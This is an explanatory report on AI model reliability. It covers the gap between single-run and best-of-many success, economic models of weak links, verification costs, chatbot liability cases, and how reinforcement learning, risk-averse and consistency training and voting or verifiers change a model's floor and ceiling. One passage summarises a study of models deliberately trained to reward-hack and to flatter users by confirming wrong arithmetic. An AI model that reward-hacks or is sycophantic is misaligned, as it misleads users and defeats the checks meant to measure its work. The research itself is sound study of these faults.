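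Accuracy can also fall during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes in later ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering did not. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents got 58% of steps right in the first third of long runs and 44% in the last third.

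METR's data seem to show the opposite. The half-life model in the previous section assumes a constant risk of failure per minute, but Ord, who proposed the model, has since withdrawn that assumption. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a re-analysis in which the risk falls as tasks get longer, for every model tested. Both findings could be right, because METR compares different tasks, and a mixture of safe and risky tasks can produce a falling risk even if agents get slightly worse during each run. With the new estimate, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 1.4 minutes, instead of the 23.5 minutes that constant risk implies. Ord considers such figures deeply uncertain, because another curve fits the data equally well and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

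Multiplying success rates therefore gives only a rough estimate of reliability on longer tasks. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten models, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. Multiplication predicts 33% for tasks four times as long, but the model achieved 22.2%, perhaps because it persisted in its errors. Across all ten models, however, the average was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, well above the roughly 34% that multiplication predicts.

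### Weak links

The same multiplication appears in an economic model from Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the O-rings whose malfunction at a low temperature caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode. A product requires n tasks, and a worker's skill, q, is the expected share of the product's maximum value that remains after that worker's task. The product's expected value is proportional to all the q's multiplied together. A firm can't make up for low quality with quantity, so two mediocre chefs do not replace one good one.

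Reliability is worth most to firms that are already careful. Suppose an AI model takes over one step of a ten-step process and gets it right 90% of the time, where a person got it right 99% of the time. If the other nine steps each go right 99% of the time, the share of good products falls from 90% to 82%. If they go right only 80% of the time, it falls from 13% to 12%. A developer that wants to sell to banks or hospitals therefore needs a higher floor than one that sells to customers who already expect many mistakes.

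*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to AI. When a machine takes over one task, workers can spend more time on the others and do them better, so a firm may have to automate several tasks together before automation is profitable. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects weak links to delay large gains in economic growth until AI can do nearly all of the tasks. He adds that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner, since an attacker can do great harm by breaking a single link. An attacker who can keep trying can use a model with a low floor if its ceiling is high.

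A business can also tolerate a low floor if checking takes little time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a case where AI carries out several steps in a row and a worker checks only the final output. The worker rejects each failure and starts again, so if a check takes time t, the expected checking time is t divided by the product of the steps' success rates.

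In one example, AI does three steps in a row, with success rates of 95%, 30% and 90%, so the whole chain works on 26% of attempts. Checking the final output takes 4 units of time per attempt, so a good result takes 15.6 units on average. If the firm instead gave each step to a person or AI, depending on which took less time on that step alone, the total would be 35.4 units. The firm therefore saves time by letting AI do all three steps, including the one it fails 70% of the time.

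This depends on failures being random and on the worker catching all of them. If the model failed systematically on the middle step, the worker could keep starting again and never get a usable result. Demirer and colleagues also find that small improvements in AI may make little difference until one makes a longer chain worthwhile, after which costs start to fall much faster.

### The cost of checking

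The ceiling matters more than the floor when a verifier is easy to run and never accepts a wrong answer. If a model solves a problem in 30% of independent runs, ten attempts have a 97% chance of including a correct answer, which the verifier can identify. Without a verifier, the user gets one answer, which has a 30% chance of being right.

Computer-checked mathematics comes close to this ideal. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that a checker that wrongly rejects some valid proofs does little harm, because the model can try again. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. People who rely on a formally verified proof don't need to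 know how many attempts failed before it, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they care about.

The 97% also assumes that the model has the same 30% chance on every problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a small Llama model that solved problems from a mathematics test 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

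Most verifiers, such as unit tests and AI judges, also accept some wrong answers. If the model is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is right is

ap / (ap + b(1 − p))

Iyengar shows that the success rate can't exceed this limit however many times the model tries. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The limit is 80% on a problem that the model solves in 30% of runs, but it falls to 23% on a problem that the model solves in 3% of runs, because most of the answers that pass are then wrong.

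Stroebl and colleagues penalized those wrong answers. On the 164 programming problems OpenAI had used to test Codex, they scored each correct program as a gain of 1 and each wrong program that passed the tests as a loss of up to 8. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty was large, the best number of attempts for some weak models was zero.

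A comparison shows when each kind of model is worth more. Suppose a correct answer is worth $100. An erratic model has a 30% chance of success on each run, while a steady model always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Checking catches every error, and generating answers costs nothing. A user who checks answers runs the erratic model up to ten times per task, stopping at the first correct answer, which takes 3.2 checks on average. The same user runs the steady model once.

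| Situation | Expected value, erratic model | Expected value, steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Checks are free | $97 | $90 |
| Each check costs $20 | $32 | $70 |
| No checks, and an error costs $50 | −$5 | $85 |
| No checks, and an error costs $1,000 | −$670 | −$10 |

With checks, the erratic model is the better choice only if each check costs less than about $3.20. The steady model is worth using without a $20 check as long as an error costs less than $200. If it succeeded on 99% of tasks, that limit would be $2,000. So when a developer cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, customers can skip the check on work where mistakes cost ten times as much. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which small changes in ability can make a worker switch abruptly from doing a task alone to delegating it with checks, or from checking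 to not checking.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of checking it, because experts are scarce and some mistakes take a long time to show. If so, the floor will matter more each year. Cheap AI judges could slow this trend, but different judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges.

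### Augmentation and automation

Whether anyone checks the output also depends on the product. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which members of the team behind the agent reliability study sent to the US government, distinguishes augmentation from automation. In augmentation, a person reviews the output before it takes effect, as a programmer does with a coding assistant. In automation, the output takes effect without review, as when a chatbot grants a refund. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. The Princeton researchers think human review explains why coding assistants became so popular despite their mistakes.

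Suppose a company's agent decides 200 refund requests a day and gets 90% right. If nobody reviews the decisions, 20 customers a day receive a wrong one. To catch those 20, the company has to pay someone to check all 200. A developer that raises the floor far enough can save the company that cost, so developers have a strong commercial reason to try.

Inconsistency causes a further problem when nobody reviews the output. The Princeton researchers imagine an airline's agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two, which they regard as a security weakness and a legal risk. Customers could exploit this by resubmitting claims. If an agent wrongly approves an invalid claim 40% of the time, someone who submits it five times has a 92% chance of at least one approval, so a high pass@5 is bad for the airline.

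The two uses overlap. A reviewer who approves everything provides no more protection than full automation. In the chains that Demirer and colleagues describe, a person checks only the last step. When several agents work together, one can build on another's mistake before any person sees it.

### Scale and liability

Rare failures become frequent when enough people use a model. If a billion people each ask one question a day and one answer in a million is harmful, the model gives 1,000 harmful answers every day. A single user would see one about every 2,700 years on average. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three million clean test runs to show that the rate is no higher than one in a million. The developer may well learn of such failures from users first.

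Companies may also have to pay when their systems give people wrong information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The Princeton researchers cite the case as establishing that organisations are legally responsible for their agents' outputs. That is a strong reading of a small-claims decision, which doesn't bind other courts. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars, but if a company has millions of customers, the same mistake could lead to many such claims.

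A model's developer may face less legal risk than a company that offers the model to customers. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host who sued for defamation over an accusation ChatGPT had invented, partly because OpenAI warns users about such errors. These are only two cases under different laws, but they suggest that much of the legal pressure on developers may come through their business customers.

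Consistency alone would not protect a company from such claims, because a chatbot that gives every customer the same wrong answer creates more liability than one that gives it occasionally. The Princeton researchers also mention New York City's official chatbot, which in 2024 gave wrong answers to ten journalists who all asked it the same question.

### Developers' stated reasons and the pull of the ceiling

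Kelly and colleagues, who built Humanity's First Exam at Google DeepMind, give two main reasons for measuring the floor. First, when models succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, people become confused and frustrated about where they are worth using. Second, for many automated, urgent or critical tasks, people can use a model only if they are highly confident it won't fail. Google's flagship model ranked behind OpenAI's on the benchmark, so the benchmark is unlikely to be just advertising.

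Anthropic's guide for engineers also appeals to what customers expect, and OpenAI's worst-case test in HealthBench shows a similar concern about medical advice.

Developers get more publicity for peak performance than for reliability. A company can announce a gold medal or a famous proof after one success, however many attempts it took. Kelly and colleagues complain that standard benchmarks measure the ceiling on increasingly specialised tasks and hide failures on simple ones. Even when a score is based on single runs, improving reliability from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 points on a leaderboard.

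The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary of the Princeton results, suggests these incentives have had an effect. Calibration and safety have improved much more than consistency and discrimination, so developers may not yet be training for the latter two. This is weak evidence about developers' priorities, because consistency may be harder to improve, and a model that consistently fails also scores well on Princeton's measure of it.

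Ordinary leaderboards reward some of the work on the floor. Raising a model's success rate on a task from 80% to 100% improves its pass@1 score as much as raising it from 0% to 20% on a harder task. But once the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, testers usually switch to a harder one, and the few remaining failures no longer affect the rankings.

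## Can training raise the floor, and does it lower the ceiling?

Training can raise the floor. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, the usual method for reasoning models, makes a model regularly solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. In most experiments on open models, it also lowers the ceiling, because the trained model solves fewer problems than the model it started from when both models get hundreds of attempts per problem. Researchers disagree about how general this loss is, and some newer methods avoid most of it.

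### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it to be useful, a stage they call post-training. For tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, they often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A popular version, GRPO, repeats these steps many times:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often 8 or 16.
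2. A verifier gives each answer a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software compares each score with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it become less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. After the adjustment, the model is a little more likely to reason on similar problems as it did in the two right answers. After many repetitions, it may solve them nearly every time.

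Raising the success rate on a problem from 50% to 90% has a large effect on the floor. It increases pass^8 from 0.4% to 43%, while pass@8 starts at 99.6% and can barely rise.

When all eight answers are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand runs, a group of eight has only a 0.8% chance of including a success. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new reasoning therefore give no signal. The model also learns nothing when all eight answers are right. A model with a 99% success rate gets all eight right 92% of the time, so it learns slowly from its rare failures.

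### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six sets of problems ranging from school exercises to the AIME, a difficult American competition. They also tested programming, as well as mathematical questions that include pictures.

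The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Another experiment followed a model through its training. The share of training problems it solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

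The curves cross because training pushes some success rates towards 100% and others towards zero. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of runs and problem B in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. The average success rate rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that the model stops solving B because it can commit to a wrong approach before it has sampled one of the rare right answers.

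Yue and colleagues also concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. A base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version could. In a check on only two problems, a base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, but distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger one, raised the whole curve.

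### Lucky guesses and longer training

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a correct answer only if another AI model judged the reasoning behind it to be correct too. By this measure, a trained version of Qwen2.5-32B beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

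Guessing can't explain the whole pattern, though. Yue and colleagues read the base model's answers to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. On the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five out of six. These samples are small, but the curves also crossed in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests.

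*Beyond Pass@k: Breadth-Depth Metrics for Reasoning Boundaries* (2025) proposes counting the problems a model solves in at least a set share of its runs. This penalises guessing, but it also ignores problems the model solves rarely but by sound reasoning, so it can't show whether the ceiling has fallen.

Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. ProRL (2025), an NVIDIA project, argued that a model begins to find new kinds of solution when trained for much longer on more varied problems, though Wen and colleagues note that it also reported some loss on pass@k. A related NVIDIA report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in five fields, which took around 16,000 GPU-hours. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself, and the developers periodically replaced that copy with a newer one so the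 model could keep changing. Average pass@1 improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These results measure success on single attempts, so they don't show a higher ceiling.

*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why longer training might help. At first, the model mostly reinforces the successful choices it already makes often, and better but rarer choices gain nothing. Once the common choices are nearly certain, they can hardly gain more probability, and a rare success can start to take probability from them.

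Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough to raise the ceiling. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes over about 7,500 mathematics problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. NVIDIA's model may have kept improving because its training problems were much more varied.

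### Gains and losses in the 2026 studies

The same experiment showed that a falling total can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number that it could solve became unsolvable. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar imbalance across several trained models.

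Chen, Zheng and colleagues then trained the model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Their method could learn from these problems because it scored every wrong answer −1 instead of comparing its score with the average for the eight. This made those wrong answers less likely and all other answers more likely, including correct ones the model had not yet tried.

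Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, but *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on three agent benchmarks. On one of them, a simulated online shop called WebShop, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 attempted each task 128 times.

| Result over 128 runs | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded every time | 0.0% of tasks | 26.0% of tasks |
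| Succeeded sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training raised the floor (pass^128) from 0% to 26% and lowered the ceiling (pass@128) from 87.6% to 56%. A customer who wants one purchase made correctly is much better off with the post-trained model, even though it can no longer do some tasks. The base model overtook the post-trained model at about three attempts, whereas the smallest Gemma base model was still behind its post-trained version at 128. Larger models may have more to lose because they start with more ways of solving a task.

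The loss may be a different size in ordinary use, because Oh and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the post-trained models and gave the base models a more forgiving way to call tools. Post-training also involved several methods, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the difference.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained models beat their base models at every number of attempts tested on four interactive benchmarks, including programming and database queries. But the trained models' individual steps were no better on average. When a trained 4-billion-parameter model and its base model faced the same situation in a programming task, the trained model chose the better next step only 46.8% of the time. After a deliberately inserted error, that rose to 67.3%, and the trained model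 went on to finish 38.5% of those tasks, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

Training had therefore mostly taught the model to recover from mistakes, which current agents do badly. Recovery takes extra turns, so the advantage shrank when the researchers allowed only a few turns, and on some tasks it reversed. Model size may partly explain why Zhu and colleagues disagree with Oh and colleagues, whose small models also lost less.

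Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect depends on what the base model can already do:

- If it sometimes produces a complete solution, training makes that solution more frequent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes such a case, in which the base model could solve all 29 problems that training had "fixed" within 64 attempts.
- If it can do every step but rarely combines them, training can teach the combination and raise the ceiling, provided that some complete solutions turn up.
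- If it can't do the steps, it needs other training first.

In Qu's experiments with three small models, some versions had mastered every step but learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. A modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the steps was enough for them to begin learning from it.

### Models that proved open problems

AI models solved several open mathematical problems in 2026, which would be odd if their training could only make them repeat what they already did.

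Raising the floor on short tasks can raise the ceiling on long ones. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps, each of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the proof about once in 28,500 attempts. At 99.5% per step, it succeeds in 37% of attempts. A test of single steps would show only an improvement in reliability, but the model can now usually find a proof within a few attempts that was previously out of reach. Real proofs allow for backtracking, so these numbers are only illustrative.

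Zhu and colleagues measured something similar on command-line tasks. The trained model's individual commands were nearly as likely under the base model as the base model's own. But the full text of a successful run, including the written reasoning, was about 10^99 times as likely under the trained model as under the base model. This doesn't mean the base model was 10^99 times less likely to succeed, because many other texts would also have succeeded.

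The claim that the base model "could already" find a solution also depends on the number of attempts. Every possible text has some tiny probability, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, so with unlimited attempts a base model could prove anything that has a proof. The comparison should therefore use a number of attempts that is practical to run. If training raises the chance of a proof from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, it has in practice raised the ceiling. Milletarì and Kundu make the related point that a model's current pass@k doesn't limit what it can do after further training.

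The crossing curves also come from open models with at most about 35 billion parameters, and outsiders can't run the base versions of the strongest closed models. The 2026 proofs fit the finding that standard training mainly raises the floor on problems of moderate length, but they are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

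### Training on the worst outcomes

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average score, which lets many good answers make up for a terrible one. Risk-averse training instead maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Suppose ten answers to a prompt score 90, 90, 90, 85, 85, 80, 80, 75, 40 and 15. Their mean is 73, but their CVaR at 20% is the mean of the two lowest scores, 27.5. A model that scored 70 every time would have a slightly lower mean and a far higher CVaR. At 100%, CVaR equals the mean, and as the share shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst outcome.

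In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models trained at different risk levels. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and another was to avoid harmful replies. A separate AI model scored the answers, and higher scores are better.

| Training aimed at | Reviews: worst 20% | Reviews: worst 80% | Harmlessness: worst 20% | Harmlessness: worst 80% |
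|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% of answers | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Worst 90% of answers | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |

Training on the worst answers helped throughout for harmlessness. For film reviews, it improved the worst answers but lowered the broader average, though this drop is uncertain because scores varied so much between repetitions (a standard deviation of about 0.25). Liu and colleagues also built a single model whose risk level the user can set, and it came close to the best specialised model at each level. These results are for a model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, though the researchers also ran experiments with up to 8 billion.

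CVaR is awkward when answers are either right or wrong. If a model's failure rate on a problem falls from 30% to 25%, its worst 20% of runs are still all failures, so its CVaR at 20% stays at zero despite the improvement. *RiskPO* (2025) nevertheless adapted a risk-averse objective to checked answers. It outperformed GRPO in mathematics, programming and tasks with pictures, and also widened the range of problems the model could solve. One possible reason is that the worst outcomes across a mixed set of problems come mostly from the hard ones, so focusing training on those outcomes can raise the ceiling too.

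Very rare failures pose a different problem because they seldom appear during training. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing in a group of eight runs. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by sampling low-scoring answers more often, so the model gets more training in avoiding them.

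### Rewarding every success or any success

Developers can also reward answers as a group. To train for pass^k, they reward a group of k answers only if all are right, and to train for pass@k, they reward it if at least one is right. How much each objective gains from a small increase in the success rate p is given by its derivative, which is kp^(k−1) for pass^k and k(1−p)^(k−1) for pass@k. The values for groups of eight are as follows.

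| Current success rate | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass@8 | Gain in pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 0.0000008 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.0000008 | 3.8 |

Training for pass^8 would therefore concentrate on problems the model already solves most of the time and give almost no help with those it rarely solves. Training for pass@8 does the reverse. Both objectives largely neglect problems the model solves about half the time, whereas the ordinary objective treats them like any others.

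*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the simplest way to train for pass@k, which is to divide the model's answers to a problem into groups of k, score each group as a unit, and compare the groups. A second right answer in the same group adds nothing to the score, so training pushes the model less toward a single approach. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, found that training for pass@k made progress on hard problems where ordinary training had stalled. Lowering k during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k, presumably because the model first explored and then learned to repeat what worked.

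The floor can also rise without reinforcement learning. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) trained agents to imitate a stronger model's work on command-line tasks. When the examples were limited to about 4,000 tokens, the agent solved 24 tasks, but 15 of them only once or twice in eight attempts. Training on examples three times as long mostly helped the agent succeed more often on tasks it could already solve, probably because short excerpts rarely include the long stretches of trial and correction that such tasks need.

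### Training for the same answer across rewordings

Consistency training raises the floor across rewordings by teaching a model to give similar answers to equivalent prompts. For example, the training software might compare the model's answers to two wordings of a question and adjust the model to make those answers more similar. This avoids the work of preparing an answer key, but it doesn't favour correct answers over incorrect ones.

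Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 60% of runs. On another question, it gives the same wrong answer in 60% of runs and the right answer in the rest. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, it will always get the first right and the second wrong. Average accuracy stays at 50%. The floor rises on the first question, but a random failure on the second becomes systematic.

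*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in a medical model that answers questions about images. Training for consistency alone taught the model to answer "Yes" to everything, which made it almost perfectly consistent but reduced its accuracy to chance. Adding a second objective that rewarded correct answers prevented this.

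Consistency training can also entrench bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to 108 models deliberately trained to have faults. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80% of runs. But sycophancy, here meaning confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often got worse.

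Africa and Mani suggest that training removes faults that depend on the wording and strengthens those that don't. Their controls complicate this explanation, because retraining a model on its own answers without selecting the consistent ones produced much of the improvement.

Consistency training can therefore make a model consistently wrong if nothing checks its answers. When correct answers are available, developers can train on many wordings of a question, each paired with the same correct answer. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) reviews this approach among others. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewarded similar answers across paraphrases and checked accuracy separately, to make sure the model hadn't become consistent by being vague. This check is much harder to apply to open-ended questions with no answer key.

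### Less varied output

A person who wants one dependable answer loses little when a model stops producing alternatives. The loss matters to a writer who asks for 20 plots and gets 20 versions of the same one, or to a research team that can test hundreds of ideas and needs only one to work. Oh et al. suggest that a large base model may serve such a team better than its post-trained version, if a verifier can pick out the successes.

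The evidence on creative work is less direct than the evidence on search, because pass@k counts correct solutions, not different ideas. However, Chen, Zheng and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on human preferences makes a model's output less varied. In some of the trained models that Wu and colleagues examined, the choice of individual tokens had become more random while the final answers had become more alike, so superficial variety can be misleading. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts.

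Changes to the training itself work better. Chen, Zheng and colleagues compared several such changes on their 7-billion-parameter model. Their own method gives the most weight to problems the model fails in all eight attempts, and skips those it solves in at least four.

| Training | OlympiadBench pass@1 | OlympiadBench pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
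| 20 passes through the problems | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| Stopped after 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| Skipping mostly solved problems | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

Stopping training early recovered much of the lost ceiling. Skipping mostly solved problems recovered all of it and kept most of the gain in pass@1. However, this method stops training on problems that the model solves half the time, which have a pass^8 of only 0.4%. It therefore probably gives up part of the floor, so it suits a search tool better than a customer service agent.

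Other methods let developers control how strongly training concentrates a model's answers. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) does this by adjusting the k in pass@k. Oh and colleagues instead change the temperature during training, raising it for problems the model finds hard and lowering it for easy ones. In two agent environments, this improved single-run accuracy and let the model solve more tasks over repeated attempts than training at a fixed temperature did.

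## How can a system be more reliable than the model inside it?

Companies that buy access to a model usually can't retrain it, but they can build a system around it that fails less often than the model alone. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks. Its first plan was valid for 40 of 100 problems. When a program checked each plan and returned invalid ones with feedback for GPT-4 to revise, 88 of the 100 final plans were valid.

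### Majority voting

A simpler method is to run the model several times and use the most common answer. If a model is right 80% of the time and its runs are independent, the majority answer from five runs is right 94% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right 32% of the time.

| Success rate of one run | Majority of 5 runs | Majority of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
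| 20% | 5.8% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| 80% | 94.2% | over 99.9% |

The table assumes that all wrong answers are the same, as they are for a yes-or-no question. When wrong answers vary, the right answer can win with less than half of the votes, so voting helps as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. For example, voting helps if a model gives the right answer in 40% of runs and each of six wrong answers in 10%.

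Voting therefore corrects random errors but makes systematic ones more consistent. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of its yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on the other half. A single run is then right 60% of the time on average. Five votes raise this average to 63%, but 101 votes lower it to 51%, because the system then gets nearly every question in the first half right and nearly every question in the second half wrong.

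Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is hard for computer code because many different programs can correctly solve the same problem. In *DIANOIA* (2026), a paper on systems with several agents, voting among five samples added only 2.0 points on a set of programming problems and 0.5 points on a test of calling software functions.

Some failures are so systematic that voting has almost no chance of fixing them. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 97 tasks modelled on industrial quality-control projects. At certain points, the agent must decide whether its data justify the next analysis, then continue, stop or switch to a different one. It should switch in 18 of the tasks, typically because a chart has shown that a manufacturing process is unstable, so the agent should look for the cause instead of calculating how well the process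 meets its specifications.

Each of the 13 models attempted each of these 18 tasks three times. Eleven models never got all three runs right on any task, and the best did so on only two. Of the 234 first attempts, 6 took the right route and 216 did the calculation that the chart had ruled out. Peng and colleagues didn't test voting, but a majority vote would almost always have chosen that calculation.

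Polling different models wouldn't have helped much either, because they made the same mistake. In another task, factory inspectors disagreed too much about which circuit boards to reject, even after the factory rewrote its criteria. All 13 models calculated the level of agreement correctly, then analysed the inspectors' unreliable decisions anyway.

These scores make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because they count a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent's report doesn't rely on it. Experts reviewed a sample of reports from 11 of the models and estimated that the agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where they should have stopped or switched.

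### Checking and retrying

A verifier can fix failures that voting can't, because it can choose a right answer that is in the minority. How much it helps depends on how often it accepts wrong answers (its false-acceptance rate) and rejects right ones (its false-rejection rate).

A model that is right 80% of the time can reach 99% by retrying until a verifier accepts its answer, if the verifier accepts every right answer and only 4% of wrong ones. The following table shows the results.

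| False acceptances | False rejections | Accepted answers that are right | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 2% | 82.4% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 20% | 97.0% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 50% | 99.5% | 2.5 |

Even a verifier that rejects half of all right answers can be the best choice if it almost never accepts a wrong one.

The table also assumes that the model has the same 80% chance of success on every attempt. If the model always fails a task, unlimited retries guarantee a wrong answer, because the verifier will eventually accept one. With a limit of five attempts, a verifier with a 10% false-acceptance rate accepts a wrong answer to such a task 41% of the time, and one with a 1% rate does so 5% of the time. However, with that limit, the strict verifier in the last row of the table would leave about 8% of the solvable tasks without an accepted answer.

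The first row of the table roughly matches how well GPT-4 judged its own plans in the blocks experiment. GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected one of 55 valid ones. A robot that relied on these judgements would carry out 92 plans, of which 54 (59%) were valid. Without any check, 55% would have been valid, so checking all 100 plans would have raised the share of valid plans by about four percentage points.

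GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may judge plans much better. But Samani and Atkeson warn that models can make similar errors if they share training data or context, so agreement between a model and its checker makes both look more reliable than they are. They recommend measuring each model's errors against an independent reference. In the blocks experiment, the program that checked plans against the task's rules was such a reference. A robot that carries out only the plans this program accepts will never carry out an invalid one, even if the model often proposes them.

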